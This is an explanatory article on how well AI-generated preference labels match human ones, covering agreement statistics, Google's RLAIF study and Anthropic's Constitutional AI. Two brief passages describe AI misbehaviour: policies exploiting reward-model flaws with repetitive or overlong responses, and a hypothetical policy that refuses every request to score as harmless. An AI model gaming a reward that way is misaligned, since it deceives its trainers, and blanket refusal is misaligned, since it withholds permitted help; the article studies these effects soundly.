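# How closely AI-feedback labels reproduce human preference labels

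## Preference labels and how agreement between them is measured

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt someone judged better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect many of these labels and use them to train their models to produce the kind of response that labelers prefer. At first the labels came from people, many of them crowdworkers, who are usually hired online without special training. Other language models now supply many of the labels at much lower cost. Some of these AI labelers follow a constitution, a written list of principles for judging responses. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the exact balance of human and AI labels used to train the latest models is unknown.

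A single label holds very little information. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. In the example, a person asked who the South African president is. One response named Jacob Zuma, and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that it is good to check recent sources. The label records that the person preferred the second, but not why or by how much. It also doesn't record whether the chosen answer was good. Lambert stresses that it is only better than the other one, and both may be wrong. Some developers ask for more detail. Anthropic's early interface gave raters an eight-point scale running from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other, but the company reduced the ratings to a win or loss before training on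 them.

Developers accept such limited data because comparing answers is easier than writing them. Few people can write an ideal answer to a hard question on demand, but many more can tell which of two answers is better.

### From labels to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three stages. In the first, the developer fine-tunes a language model to imitate good responses that people have written. In the second, the developer uses preference labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score. The reward model is often a language model itself, with the last layer replaced by one that outputs the score.

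The labels contain no scores, only wins and losses, so the developer needs a rule that connects the two. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If response A has score r(A) and response B has score r(B), then

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If responses A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A scores one point higher, its chance is about 73%, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the wins and losses in the data as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten to every score would not change the probabilities.

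In the third stage, the model in training, now called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from. Without it, the policy tends to drift towards responses that exploit flaws in the reward model, for instance by being repetitive or overly long, and that people judge to be poor. Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model that is accurate on average gives little protection, because optimization pushes the policy towards the responses that the reward model overrates. A small error in the labels can therefore grow into a large one in the policy. Some newer methods train the policy directly on the labels, without a reward model, but they depend on the labels just as much.

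In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model picks the better response instead of a person. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, an AI probability that A beats B replaces the human one, and the formula, the reward model and the reinforcement learning can stay the same. The first well-known system of this kind was Anthropic's Constitutional AI of 2022, which trained its reward model on a mixture of human and AI labels.

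### How a model produces a label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail how an AI label is made. The labelers were versions of Google's PaLM 2, a general-purpose model that was not fine-tuned for labeling. The prompt opens with instructions, which can be a simple request to say which response is better or a page of guidance like that given to human raters. Any constitution is also included as text in the prompt. One or more worked examples may follow. The prompt then gives the input and the two candidate responses, numbered 1 and 2, and ends with a phrase such as "Preferred Response=", which the model completes with a number.

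A language model outputs a probability for every token, or piece of text, that could come next. Lee and colleagues took the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescaled them to add up to one. Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.48 and "2" a probability of 0.32, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens. Dividing the first two by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.6 and 0.4. This pair of numbers is a soft label. It gives a reward model more information than "response 1" alone, because it distinguishes a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.95.

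In a variant of the method, the researchers first ask the model to explain which response is better, then add its explanation to the prompt and read off the two probabilities as before.

The order in which responses are shown affects the AI labeler's choice, though it shouldn't. Lee and colleagues showed the labeler each pair of summaries twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted how often it chose the same position both times, and so a different summary. The largest PaLM 2 model did this on 18% of pairs, a smaller one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. The direction of the bias also differed between models. When the largest model chose the same position twice, it was the first position 94% of the time, while the two smaller models chose the second position in 91% and 99% of such cases.

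Averaging the two passes removes the advantage of going first. If response A gets 0.7 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, its final share is 0.6. However, the average is uninformative if the labeler judges only by position. A labeler that always gives 0.9 to the first response will give A 0.9 and then 0.1, for an unbiased average of 0.5 that favors neither response.

### Agreement rate, kappa and alpha

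The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which two labelers choose the same response. To compare AI labels with human ones, Lee and colleagues convert each soft label into a vote for the response with the larger value, so 0.6 and 0.4 become a vote for the first response. They score each pair 1 if the AI and human labels match and 0 if they don't, then average the scores. Converting soft labels into votes discards the AI labeler's confidence, so a 0.51 counts as much as a 0.99. The agreement rate also depends on which pairs are included. For summaries, Lee and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the human rater had expressed a strong preference, which should be easier for any labeler than the full set.

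Two labelers who toss coins agree half the time, so an agreement rate on a two-way choice really starts at 50%. Chance-corrected statistics take this into account. The best known, Cohen's kappa, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two labelers would reach if each kept their own proportions of first and second choices but spread them over the pairs at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for anything worse. If each response wins about half the time, chance agreement is 0.50. An agreement rate of 78%, which is what Lee and colleagues' best labeler reached on summaries, then gives (0.78 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.56. The labeler has covered a little over half the distance from coin-tossing to perfect agreement. A widely used scale from 1977 would call this "moderate", but James (2026), in *Counting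 on Consensus*, warns that such thresholds have no universal acceptance.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of labelers, even when some labels are missing, which suits crowdwork, where few people label every item. With two labelers and no missing labels, it is almost the same as kappa.

Raw and chance-corrected agreement can differ widely when one answer is much more common than the other. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), three doctoral students sorted political texts into categories. These are classification labels, not preference labels, but the arithmetic is the same. In one task the students agreed on 90% of texts, but alpha was only 0.37 because very few texts belonged to the category. If 9% of texts belong, two people who label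 texts at random in that proportion will disagree on only about 16% of them, and the students' 10% disagreement is not much lower.

Preference labels for training mostly avoid this problem, because developers can shuffle the order of the responses so that neither position usually wins. The problem returns when two fixed systems are compared and one is plainly stronger. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) looked at 26 comparisons of GPT-3.5 with a weaker model, Alpaca-13B, on which all the human raters had agreed. The raters preferred GPT-3.5 in 92% of them, and an AI labeler, Claude 3 Sonnet, picked it every time, so the labeler matched the human verdict 92% of the time even though alpha was −0.02.

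### The ceiling

Mistakes in human labels limit how high an accurate labeler can score. Suppose that one response in every pair really is better and that people pick it 85% of the time. A labeler that always picks the better response will agree with the human labels on only 85% of pairs. A labeler that errs on 15% of pairs would get the same score if the human labels were perfect.

More generally, let people be right with probability h and the labeler with probability a, and let their mistakes be independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, and on a two-way choice that happens with probability

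a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − h).

If human labels are right 85% of the time (h = 0.85), random guessing matches them on 50% of pairs and a perfect labeler matches them on 85%, a range of only 35 points. Two people who are each right 85% of the time agree with each other on 74.5% of pairs. Human-human agreement, the usual benchmark for an AI labeler, is therefore about ten points below the maximum in this example, and a labeler can exceed it while still scoring well below that maximum.

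The formula also implies that the agreement rate understates the accuracy of any labeler that does better than chance. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a related result, that accuracy against aggregated human labels can serve as a lower bound on accuracy against the truth. The formula fails when the labeler makes the same mistakes as the human labelers, because shared errors raise agreement without raising accuracy. In the example above, an agreement rate clearly over 85% would be a warning sign, because a labeler can reach it only by repeating human mistakes.

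Many researchers have treated human-human agreement as the ceiling on model performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested this idea by simulation. They created two artificial annotators who assigned each item to one of two classes at random, with the same odds, set by the item's features. A simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of these labels, half from each annotator, and then labeled 100 new items. Over 100 runs, the average kappa was 0.16 between the two annotators and about 0.35 between the model and the annotators. The model's agreement was higher because it had learned the odds and always chose the more likely class, which removed the noise from its own labels. The result held in many further runs in which the annotators were more consistent or had different thresholds, but it could fail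 when they relied on information that the model lacked.

The model in the simulation had no information about the items except the annotators' labels, yet it agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other. An AI labeler can therefore score above human-human agreement just by imitating human labels with the noise removed, so such a score is not evidence that the labeler has judgment of its own.

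### Agreement with one person and with a majority

An AI labeler can agree with the majority vote of a group of people more often than those people agree with each other, even if it is no more accurate than any one of them. For example, if three people and an AI labeler each independently pick the better response 75% of the time, any two of the people agree when both are right (0.75 × 0.75) or both are wrong (0.25 × 0.25), which is 62.5% of pairs. The majority vote of the three people is right when at least two of them are, about 84% of the time, because one person's errors are often outvoted. The AI labeler therefore matches the majority on 0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.16, or about 67% of pairs.

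The AI is no better than anyone on the panel, although it matches the majority label on 67% of pairs and two panel members match each other on only 62.5%. The AI's figure is higher because a majority label is less noisy than one person's label. A fourth person of the same skill would also have matched the majority on 67% of pairs. Comparing the AI with the original three members' agreement with the majority is misleading in the other direction. Each of them matches the majority on about 81% of pairs because their own vote helped to make it, so the same AI looks much worse than a human.

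The effect appears in real preference data. Elangovan and colleagues reanalyzed comparisons of the chatbots Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with several human ratings for each comparison. Human raters agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.40. GPT-4, as the AI labeler, agreed with their majority label at 0.54, so it seemed to do better than the human raters. When the researchers used a single person's label instead of the majority, GPT-4's alpha fell to 0.34, and it seemed to do worse. Both GPT-4 figures are imprecise because there were only 36 comparisons, but GPT-4's labels were the same in both calculations.

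An average also doesn't show whether the agreement comes from items on which people agree or items on which they split. GPT-4 matched the human raters on 8 of the 14 comparisons here where they were unanimous, and matched the majority on 16 of 21 where they were split. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern in much larger sets of labels on whether one sentence follows from another. Over one whole set, the human alpha was 0.70 and Claude 3 Sonnet's alpha with the majority was 0.72. Where all five people had agreed, the figures were 1.00 and 0.83; on the most contested sixth of the items, they were 0.04 and 0.37. They conclude that noisy labels largely explain the apparent match with the human majority, and they show by simulation that even a random labeler can look as good as people when enough of the items are contested.

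Their conclusion is a little too strong. The human score of 1.00 is guaranteed because they selected items on which everyone had agreed, and a sixth person would probably also have fallen short of it. Nakamura and colleagues avoid this problem by holding one person out. They sort the texts by whether the other two people agree, then compare each model's labels with the held-out person's. In the tasks where people were more consistent, the 13 models matched the held-out person on about 89% of the texts the other two agreed on and 66% of the texts they disagreed on.

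Two formal tests check whether a model can replace a human annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each human annotator in turn to see which better matches the remaining annotators' labels. Replacement is considered justified if the model does significantly better than at least half of the annotators. This requires the same people to label every item, which crowdworkers seldom do. *AltRA-Test* (2026) drops that requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, swaps one for the model's label, and checks that agreement is not meaningfully lower than among the human labels alone. In trials with 18 models and 20 datasets, the models passed in about half of the setups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

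### What agreement leaves open

A labeler that passes such a test can replace a person without lowering the panel's agreement, but the panel may still be wrong. James distinguishes reliability, which is consistency among labelers, from validity, which is whether they measure what they are supposed to measure. Agreement is evidence only of reliability, because biased instructions can also produce high agreement.

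Researchers disagree about whether human labels should be the standard when AI labels differ from them. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any gap between the AI labeler's probability of preferring a response and the human one, so an AI labeler that corrected a human mistake would count as biased. Nakamura and colleagues argue that in text classification the human label should not automatically take precedence, because models and attentive people have trouble with the same ambiguous texts.

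High agreement is just as hard to interpret. Suppose an AI labeler with a constitution picks the same response as crowdworkers on 80% of pairs. It may have applied the principles and independently reached the same judgments as the crowd, which would help confirm them. It may instead have learned the crowd's habits of judgment from the human writing and ratings in its training, in which case it is reproducing those judgments. Or both may be responding to something superficial, such as the length of the answer. The agreement rate is 80% in each case, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

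## The case that AI labels can replace human labels

The practical case for AI labels is that developers collect preference labels to train better policies, and a labeler can help with that without sharing human values or having judgment of its own. If an AI labeler matches a human label about as often as a second person would, and people like the resulting policy as much as one trained on human labels, a developer loses little by switching and saves most of the cost of labeling.

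Lee and colleagues at Google argued in 2023 that AI labels can replace human labels, and published the work at a machine learning conference in 2024. Anthropic had not directly compared the two kinds of label when it developed Constitutional AI. The models in Google's study are now several generations old and its figures are out of date, but its design is still worth examining closely because it changes almost nothing except the labels.

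### One set of responses, two sets of labels

The study covered three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in a conversation, and giving harmless ones. OpenAI had already released about 92,000 pairs of summaries with human ratings, and Anthropic had released human-labeled pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, with more than 40,000 training pairs for each. The researchers had PaLM 2 label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each reward model to train a policy. Since both versions used the same prompts and responses and nearly the same training procedure, any difference between the two policies should mostly come from the labels.

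The main labeler was the largest version of PaLM 2, while the reward models and policies all started from the smallest. The labelers had gone through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow written requests, but had not been trained with reinforcement learning. So whatever they had learned about human preferences came from human writing and examples of instructions, not from RLHF.

### How often the labels matched

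Lee and colleagues measured agreement on random samples of 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task so they could try many prompts quickly. With the best prompt for each task, the AI label matched the human label on 78.0% of summary pairs, 69.1% of helpfulness pairs and 72.1% of harmlessness pairs. Guessing would match about 50%, so agreement on helpfulness was less than 40% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. All three figures are slightly inflated because each is the best result from ten or eleven prompts tried on the same pairs.

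The wording of the prompt made little difference. A bare request to pick the better summary scored 76.1%. When the researchers replaced it with a page of guidance on coherence, accuracy and coverage, and asked the model to explain its reasoning first, agreement rose to 78.0%. On helpfulness, reasoning added 1.3 points and the detailed guidance added nothing. On harmlessness the most useful addition was a pair of worked examples, which raised agreement from 69.4% to 72.1%. (The paper's text puts this gain at 1.7 points, but its own figures make it 2.7.)

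Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered agreement on summaries and helpfulness. With eight examples, agreement for the detailed summary prompt fell from 77.4% to 69.8%. Generating 16 different explanations for each pair and averaging the verdicts lowered agreement by between two and five points. The labeler seems to have learned most of the raters' standard before it was given any of their guidelines.

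Model size mattered much more. On summaries, agreement fell from 78.0% with the largest PaLM 2 model to 73.8% with a smaller one and 62.7% with the smallest. Position bias may explain part of the last drop, since it was far stronger in the smallest model.

### The comparison with human-human agreement

For summaries, Lee and colleagues compare their AI labeler's 78% agreement with human labels to a human-human agreement rate of 73–77%. They took that range from *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, the OpenAI study that produced the dataset. By this comparison, the AI labeler appears to match a person's label at least as often as another person would.

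The two figures may not cover the same pairs, though. The 78% includes only pairs with a confident human rating (1, 2, 8 or 9 on a nine-point scale). Lee and colleagues cite the human range as an estimate for the dataset and mention no such filter. If the human range also includes near-ties, the comparison favors the AI labeler, because two people would also agree more often on the clear cases.

Suppose, for example, that half of all pairs are clear, and that two people agree on 85% of the clear pairs and 65% of the rest. They then agree on 75% overall, which is in the middle of the published range. An AI labeler that scores 78% on the clear pairs would look slightly better than a person if compared with that 75%, but it is seven points worse than a person on the same pairs.

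The study doesn't report how often humans agree with each other on the two dialogue tasks, but its reward models provide another comparison. The reward model trained on human labels, though built from a much smaller model than the AI labeler, correctly predicted held-out human labels on 79.3% of summary pairs, 76.0% of helpfulness pairs and 72.1% of harmlessness pairs. So at least 76% of human helpfulness labels can be predicted, while the AI labeler matched only 69.1%. On harmlessness, the two were equally accurate. The comparison is slightly unfair to the AI labeler, because the reward model was trained on tens of thousands of labels from the same source and could learn those raters' habits.

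### What people thought of the policies

The more important test was whether people could tell policies trained on AI labels from policies trained on human labels. Human evaluators saw a prompt with responses from several policies and ranked the responses without ties. Three people ranked each of the roughly 2,000 sets collected across the study. The baseline was the model before reinforcement learning.

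The table gives win rates as the evaluators produced them and after an adjustment for length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF over baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF over baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the human-trained and AI-trained policies in the unadjusted figures, either in how often they beat the baseline or in how often they beat each other. Each policy also won about 80% of comparisons against the summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts.

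Adjusting for length matters because both policies had learned to write more, and people often judge longer responses to be better. The average summary was 164 characters for RLAIF, 161 for RLHF and 132 for the baseline. The researchers fitted a curve that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate at equal length. On summaries, this removed more than half of each policy's lead over the baseline but left the two policies close to each other, which supports replacing human labels with AI labels. However, if human and AI labelers both prefer longer responses, that would also raise the agreement between their labels.

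The RLHF and RLAIF policies had equal win rates but behaved differently. When the researchers read the summaries, they noticed that the RLHF policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as an age of 20 for a post's author who had not given one. The RLAIF policy wrote more run-on sentences and sometimes ended with a question the post had never asked, such as "How do I get over this?" A blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, but 70 is too few to rule one out.

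Two details of the study make parity somewhat less impressive. First, an AI judge helped choose the final version of both policies, so the RLHF policy also depended partly on AI feedback. The researchers took four candidates from each training run, had a language model estimate their win rates, and looked through a dozen examples by hand. Second, the published tasks are only those on which both methods worked. The researchers dropped a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, because neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement once they had adjusted for length.

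### Harmlessness

On harmless dialogue, the policy trained on AI labels (RLAIF) did better than the one trained on human labels (RLHF). Evaluators judged each response separately as harmless or harmful, because many responses were equally safe and hard to rank. They rated 88% of the RLAIF policy's responses harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline. The lead over RLHF was statistically significant and remained after adjusting for length, at 91% against 78%. RLAIF did better even though its AI labels matched human labels on only about 72% of pairs.

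This may be because labelers have to pick one response even when both are safe, which also made ranking hard. The choice is then close to arbitrary, so two labelers can disagree on many such pairs without either teaching the policy anything dangerous. If most of the disagreements were on these pairs, the agreement rate would understate how well the AI labeler recognized harm.

Human error could also have kept agreement low. Suppose the human labels were right on 75% of pairs and the AI labels on 94%, with independent mistakes. They would agree on 0.94 × 0.75 + 0.06 × 0.25, or 72% of pairs, and the AI labels would be much better training data. But accurate human labels and poor AI labels could produce the same agreement rate.

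The AI labels may have produced the 12-point lead by teaching more caution rather than better judgment about harm. A policy that refused every request would have a harmless rate close to 100%, and Lee and colleagues do not report how helpful their harmless policies remained. Until someone measures helpfulness and harmlessness in the same policy, the lead is good evidence that AI labels can make a model safer, but only weak evidence that they make it better overall.

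### Does higher agreement give a better policy?

The harmlessness result raises the question of whether the agreement rate predicts anything about the trained policy. Lee and colleagues tested this on summaries with two policies that differed only in the prompt given to the labeler. One prompt produced 76.1% agreement and the other 78.0%. Evaluators preferred the policy trained on the higher-agreement labels 59% of the time, which suggests that even a gain of about two percentage points in agreement can improve the policy.

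Other results from the same study suggest that a labeler's agreement with humans did not consistently predict how well the models trained on its labels performed. The smallest PaLM 2 labeler agreed with human labels only 62.7% of the time, more than 15 points below the largest. The policy trained on its labels still beat the baseline 68% of the time, against 71% for the policy trained on the largest model's labels, and at equal length both won 59%. The reward model trained with the lower-agreement prompt was better at predicting held-out human labels, at 77.9% against 74.2%, although evaluators liked its policy less.

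Some of the variation in these win rates is noise. The same prompt produced the policy that won 71% of the time in the main evaluation and the better policy in the two-prompt test, which beat the baseline 67% of the time, so a gap of a few points between evaluations means little.

Training may also have averaged out some of the smallest labeler's random errors, just as a model of noisy annotators can be more consistent than the annotators. The reward model trained on that labeler's output matched 66.4% of held-out human labels, a higher share than its training labels matched on the high-confidence sample. Averaging does not remove consistent biases, such as a preference for longer responses.

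A developer need not reject an AI labeler because of a mediocre agreement rate, but can't rely on a high one without training a policy and having people evaluate it, as Lee and colleagues recommend.

### Labelers no better than the policy

The result with the smallest PaLM 2 labeler, which was the same size as the policy, suggests that AI labels can work even when the labeler is no larger than the model being trained. This matters to a developer training the largest model available, who has no larger model to produce the labels.

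Lee and colleagues went further with a method that drops the reward model. During training, the labeler rates each new response from 1 to 10. The researchers take the probability that it gives to each number and compute the average:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10).

A labeler that gives the scores 7 and 8 a probability of one half each produces a final score of 7.5. The researchers rescale this to a number between −1 and 1 and use it as the reward. The labeler judges what the policy is writing now, whereas a reward model learns from responses written before training and becomes less reliable as the policy changes.

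With the smallest PaLM 2 model as labeler, policies trained this way beat the baseline 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpful dialogue. On summaries, evaluators also preferred them 60% of the time to policies trained by the ordinary method with the same labeler. On helpful dialogue, the labeler and the starting policy were the same model, so the model improved using only its own ratings. That is possible if judging an answer is easier for models than writing one, as it is for people.

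### Cost, and mixing the two kinds of label

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost about $0.06 and a human label about $0.67. The AI figure is based on GPT-4's prices in September 2023 and assumes the model labels each pair twice, once in each order, with 830 tokens of input and 61 tokens of explanation each time. The human figure is based on the price of Google's own human labeling service, about $0.11 per 50 words, and an average of 304 words to read per label. Labeling the 92,000 pairs in the summary dataset would therefore cost roughly $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with humans. These estimates exclude the cost of training human raters and setting up the AI labeler.

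The main experiment used the same pairs for AI and human labels, so it understates what this saving could buy. A developer could have bought about eleven AI labels for the price of one human label. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the extra labels would have made the policy trained on AI labels outperform the one trained on human labels.

The researchers tested whether AI labels help a developer who already has human ones. In the one setup they tried, they trained a summarization reward model on both kinds together. The resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained with human labels alone, and won 48% of direct comparisons with it. Neither result showed a significant difference between the two policies, so the researchers detected no benefit from adding AI labels. As alternatives, they suggest training on AI labels first and then collecting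 human labels on the improved policy's responses, or adding far more AI labels than human ones.

The parity result also makes this failure less surprising. If the AI labels carry mostly the same information as the human labels, they can replace the human labels but add little to them.

### The same tasks with other labelers

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement again on the same three tasks, to justify using AI labelers in its own training experiments. It tested ten models on a 1,000-pair subset of the test data. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results cover a newer generation than the earlier measurements did, but not current models.

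Each labeler chose between two responses after seeing both and, in a separate test, scored each response on its own from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the higher-scoring response as the labeler's choice in the second test. The table shows three of the larger labelers, with PaLM 2 and the small human-trained reward model for comparison.

| Source of the choice | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
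|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, choosing (Lee and colleagues) | 78.0% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Reward model trained on human labels (Lee and colleagues) | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4, choosing (He and colleagues) | 72.9% | 73.7% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4, scoring | 76.1% | 73.8% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, choosing | 72.8% | 68.1% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, scoring | 79.3% | 74.3% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2 72B, choosing | 71.4% | 71.2% | 67.2% |
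| Qwen2 72B, scoring | 75.0% | 73.3% | 73.9% |

How labelers are asked now matters a great deal. Changes in wording had shifted PaLM 2's agreement by two or three points in most cases, but asking GPT-4 for scores instead of a choice raised its agreement on harmlessness by more than 23 points. Scoring produced higher agreement for every labeler on every task where He and colleagues could measure both methods.

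Position bias explains part of the gap. To measure agreement on choices between two responses, He and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and averaged the two agreement rates. A labeler that picks the same position both times matches the human label exactly once, so each such pair counts as 50% agreement. If this happens on 20% of pairs and the labeler matches the human on 80% of the rest, its overall agreement is 74%. Scoring one response at a time avoids position bias.

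Scoring often gives two responses the same number, and He and colleagues do not explain how they counted those ties. If they left them out, the scoring figures cover only pairs that the labeler scored differently, which are probably the easier ones. The models' safety training may also have interfered with their harmlessness labels. The two Llama 3 models gave so many invalid answers on that task that He and colleagues could not report a result for them.

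There is no human-human agreement figure for this sample and no mention of a confidence filter. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 are at the bottom of the older human-human range for summaries, 73–77%, when they choose between two summaries. When they score summaries instead, GPT-4 is inside the range and Llama 3.1 is above it. With 1,000 pairs, sampling error alone is nearly three points either way, so it would be hard to claim more than that these labelers are roughly at the human level on summaries.

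In the harmlessness column, a model predicts the human labels 80% of the time. This suggests the labels are less noisy than PaLM 2's 72% might have suggested, so human error is a weaker explanation for that low figure. However, both datasets are public and date from 2020 and 2022, so a later model's training data may have included some of the human labels. If so, its agreement partly reflects memorization.

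### New responses and new raters

A study that collects new human labels avoids that problem. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared labels from GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model from 2025, with labels from volunteers. The questions came from two Reddit forums, AskEngineers and AskCulinary, which are part of the dataset that Google's researchers had dropped. Each pair contained one answer from a model and one from a Reddit user, and the volunteers chose the one that was more helpful to the person asking. Three volunteers labeled 60 pairs from each forum, and the researchers excluded ties.

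On engineering questions, GPT-5-nano agreed with the three volunteers on 78.0%, 72.5% and 61.7% of pairs, an average of 70.7%. The volunteers agreed with one another on 69.3%. On cooking questions, GPT-5-nano averaged 72.3% agreement with the volunteers, who averaged 77.2% with one another. Karouzos and colleagues describe GPT-5-nano as comparable to people in both cases. The raw agreement rates support this for engineering, but on cooking GPT-5-nano was about five points below the volunteers.

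Correcting for chance changes the result for the cooking questions. The labeler then agreed with the volunteers slightly more than they agreed with one another, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.30. The volunteers' raw agreement was high partly because they tended to prefer the same kind of answer. A kappa of 0.30 at 77.2% agreement implies chance agreement of about 67%, which two people would reach if each favored the same source (the model or the Reddit user) about four times in five.

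With 60 pairs or fewer per forum, neither gap means much. One volunteer's agreement with the labeler could easily be off by ten points, and the differences between volunteers were larger than any difference between people and the model. The study does show how low agreement between people can be. When they reach a kappa of only 0.25 or 0.30 with each other, an AI labeler can match that level and still predict any one person's preferences poorly.

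The labeler also answered a narrow question. Karouzos and colleagues found that models trained on engineering answers explained cooking as a problem of heat and fat, and that GPT-5-nano still tended to judge such answers helpful. When they told GPT-5-nano to expect the manner of a professional cook, the win rates of models trained only on engineering data fell by three or four points. The original check had compared the labeler with people who needed no knowledge of cooking, so it could not show whether a cook would have objected.

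### Persuasion and care

Persuasive writing is a harder test than summaries or forum answers because it leaves more room for taste. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) used AI judges to score arguments on questions such as banning single-use plastics and found that the scores correlated with human annotations. This supports using an AI judge to look for stronger arguments, but it doesn't show how often the judge and a person would agree. The correlation can be clearly positive even if they pick different winners in many close pairs.

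Lee and colleagues, who advocate AI labels, advise extreme caution in medicine, law and employment, where they think human experts trained to apply strict policies should remain the gold standard. By 2026 researchers were still using AI judges in such settings. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a simulated patient to train a model to talk with people who have dementia. The reinforcement learning used no human preference labels. Its rewards came from a large Qwen model that scored whole conversations and checked them for safety, and from fixed rules that tracked the simulated patient's distress and resistance to care.

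Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 then scored the models' responses to 200 new scenarios. It gave the trained model 0.82 out of 1 for quality of care, compared with 0.74 for the best rival training method and 0.66 for GPT-5.4 without special training. Song and colleagues also asked six caregivers and four domain experts to compare pairs of responses, and these reviewers too consistently preferred the trained model to the alternatives they saw.

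An AI judge can agree with people about which system is better more easily than it can agree with them about single pairs. Suppose people prefer system A to system B on 70% of pairs, and the judge disagrees with them on a random 30% of pairs. The judge will still choose A on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58% of pairs, and a few hundred comparisons are enough to show that A is ahead. Ranking systems therefore takes a less accurate judge than getting each label right, provided that the judge's mistakes don't favor one of the systems.

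## The case that written principles improve on crowd judgment

If AI labels are judged by how well they match human labels, an AI labeler can at best equal the people it replaces. A more ambitious view is that a model applying written principles can judge better than the crowd. On this view, agreement with the model is evidence that the crowd was right, while disagreement often suggests a mistake by the crowd.

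Suppose that crowdworkers pick the better response on 75% of pairs, that an AI labeler picks it on 90%, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree on 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 70% of pairs, and their shared choice is right on about 96% of those. On the remaining 30%, the AI labeler is right three times out of four. Under these assumptions, a developer who follows the AI label when the two differ will usually be correcting a human mistake.

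The argument depends on both assumptions. If the AI labeler were right on only 75% of pairs, like the crowd, it would be right in just half of their disagreements, and following it would introduce as many errors as it fixed. If it had learned to copy the crowd, mistakes included, the two would agree on every pair and still be right on only 75%. The argument also requires a standard for judging responses that is separate from the crowd's labels, and its supporters use the written principles.

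Another advantage of written principles is that people can read them. Nobody can read tens of thousands of preference labels and summarize what a model learns from them. In a defense of Anthropic's method, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a constitution more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. That is a good reason to write principles down, but public principles can still produce bad labels.

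### How Constitutional AI made its labels

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to replace crowd judgment with principles. The aim was to train a helpful and harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. The largest models had 52 billion parameters and are now of historical interest, but later work on AI labels builds on the method.

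The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful, which often complied with harmful requests. When someone asked for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. They then prompted the model to criticize its answer against a principle and rewrite it, and the new answer advised against the idea. They repeated this four times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time, and fine-tuned a new model on the rewritten answers. This stage used no preference labels. The AI labeler later compared responses from the fine-tuned model.

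In the second stage, that model wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful behavior. The labeler was usually a plain pretrained language model. Its prompt contained a few worked examples, the conversation, one principle and the two responses, marked (A) and (B). The researchers turned the labeler's probabilities for (A) and (B) into a soft label. Training on soft labels worked much better than on plain wins and losses.

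For each pair of responses at this stage, the researchers drew one of 16 principles at random. Many are close variants of a request to choose the less harmful response. One is to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Another uses Martin Luther King Jr. and Mahatma Gandhi as models, and a few discourage preachy or condescending responses. Bai and colleagues had the impression that varying the principle made the reward model more robust than using one throughout. They described their choice of principles as fairly ad hoc and thought a larger group should redo it.

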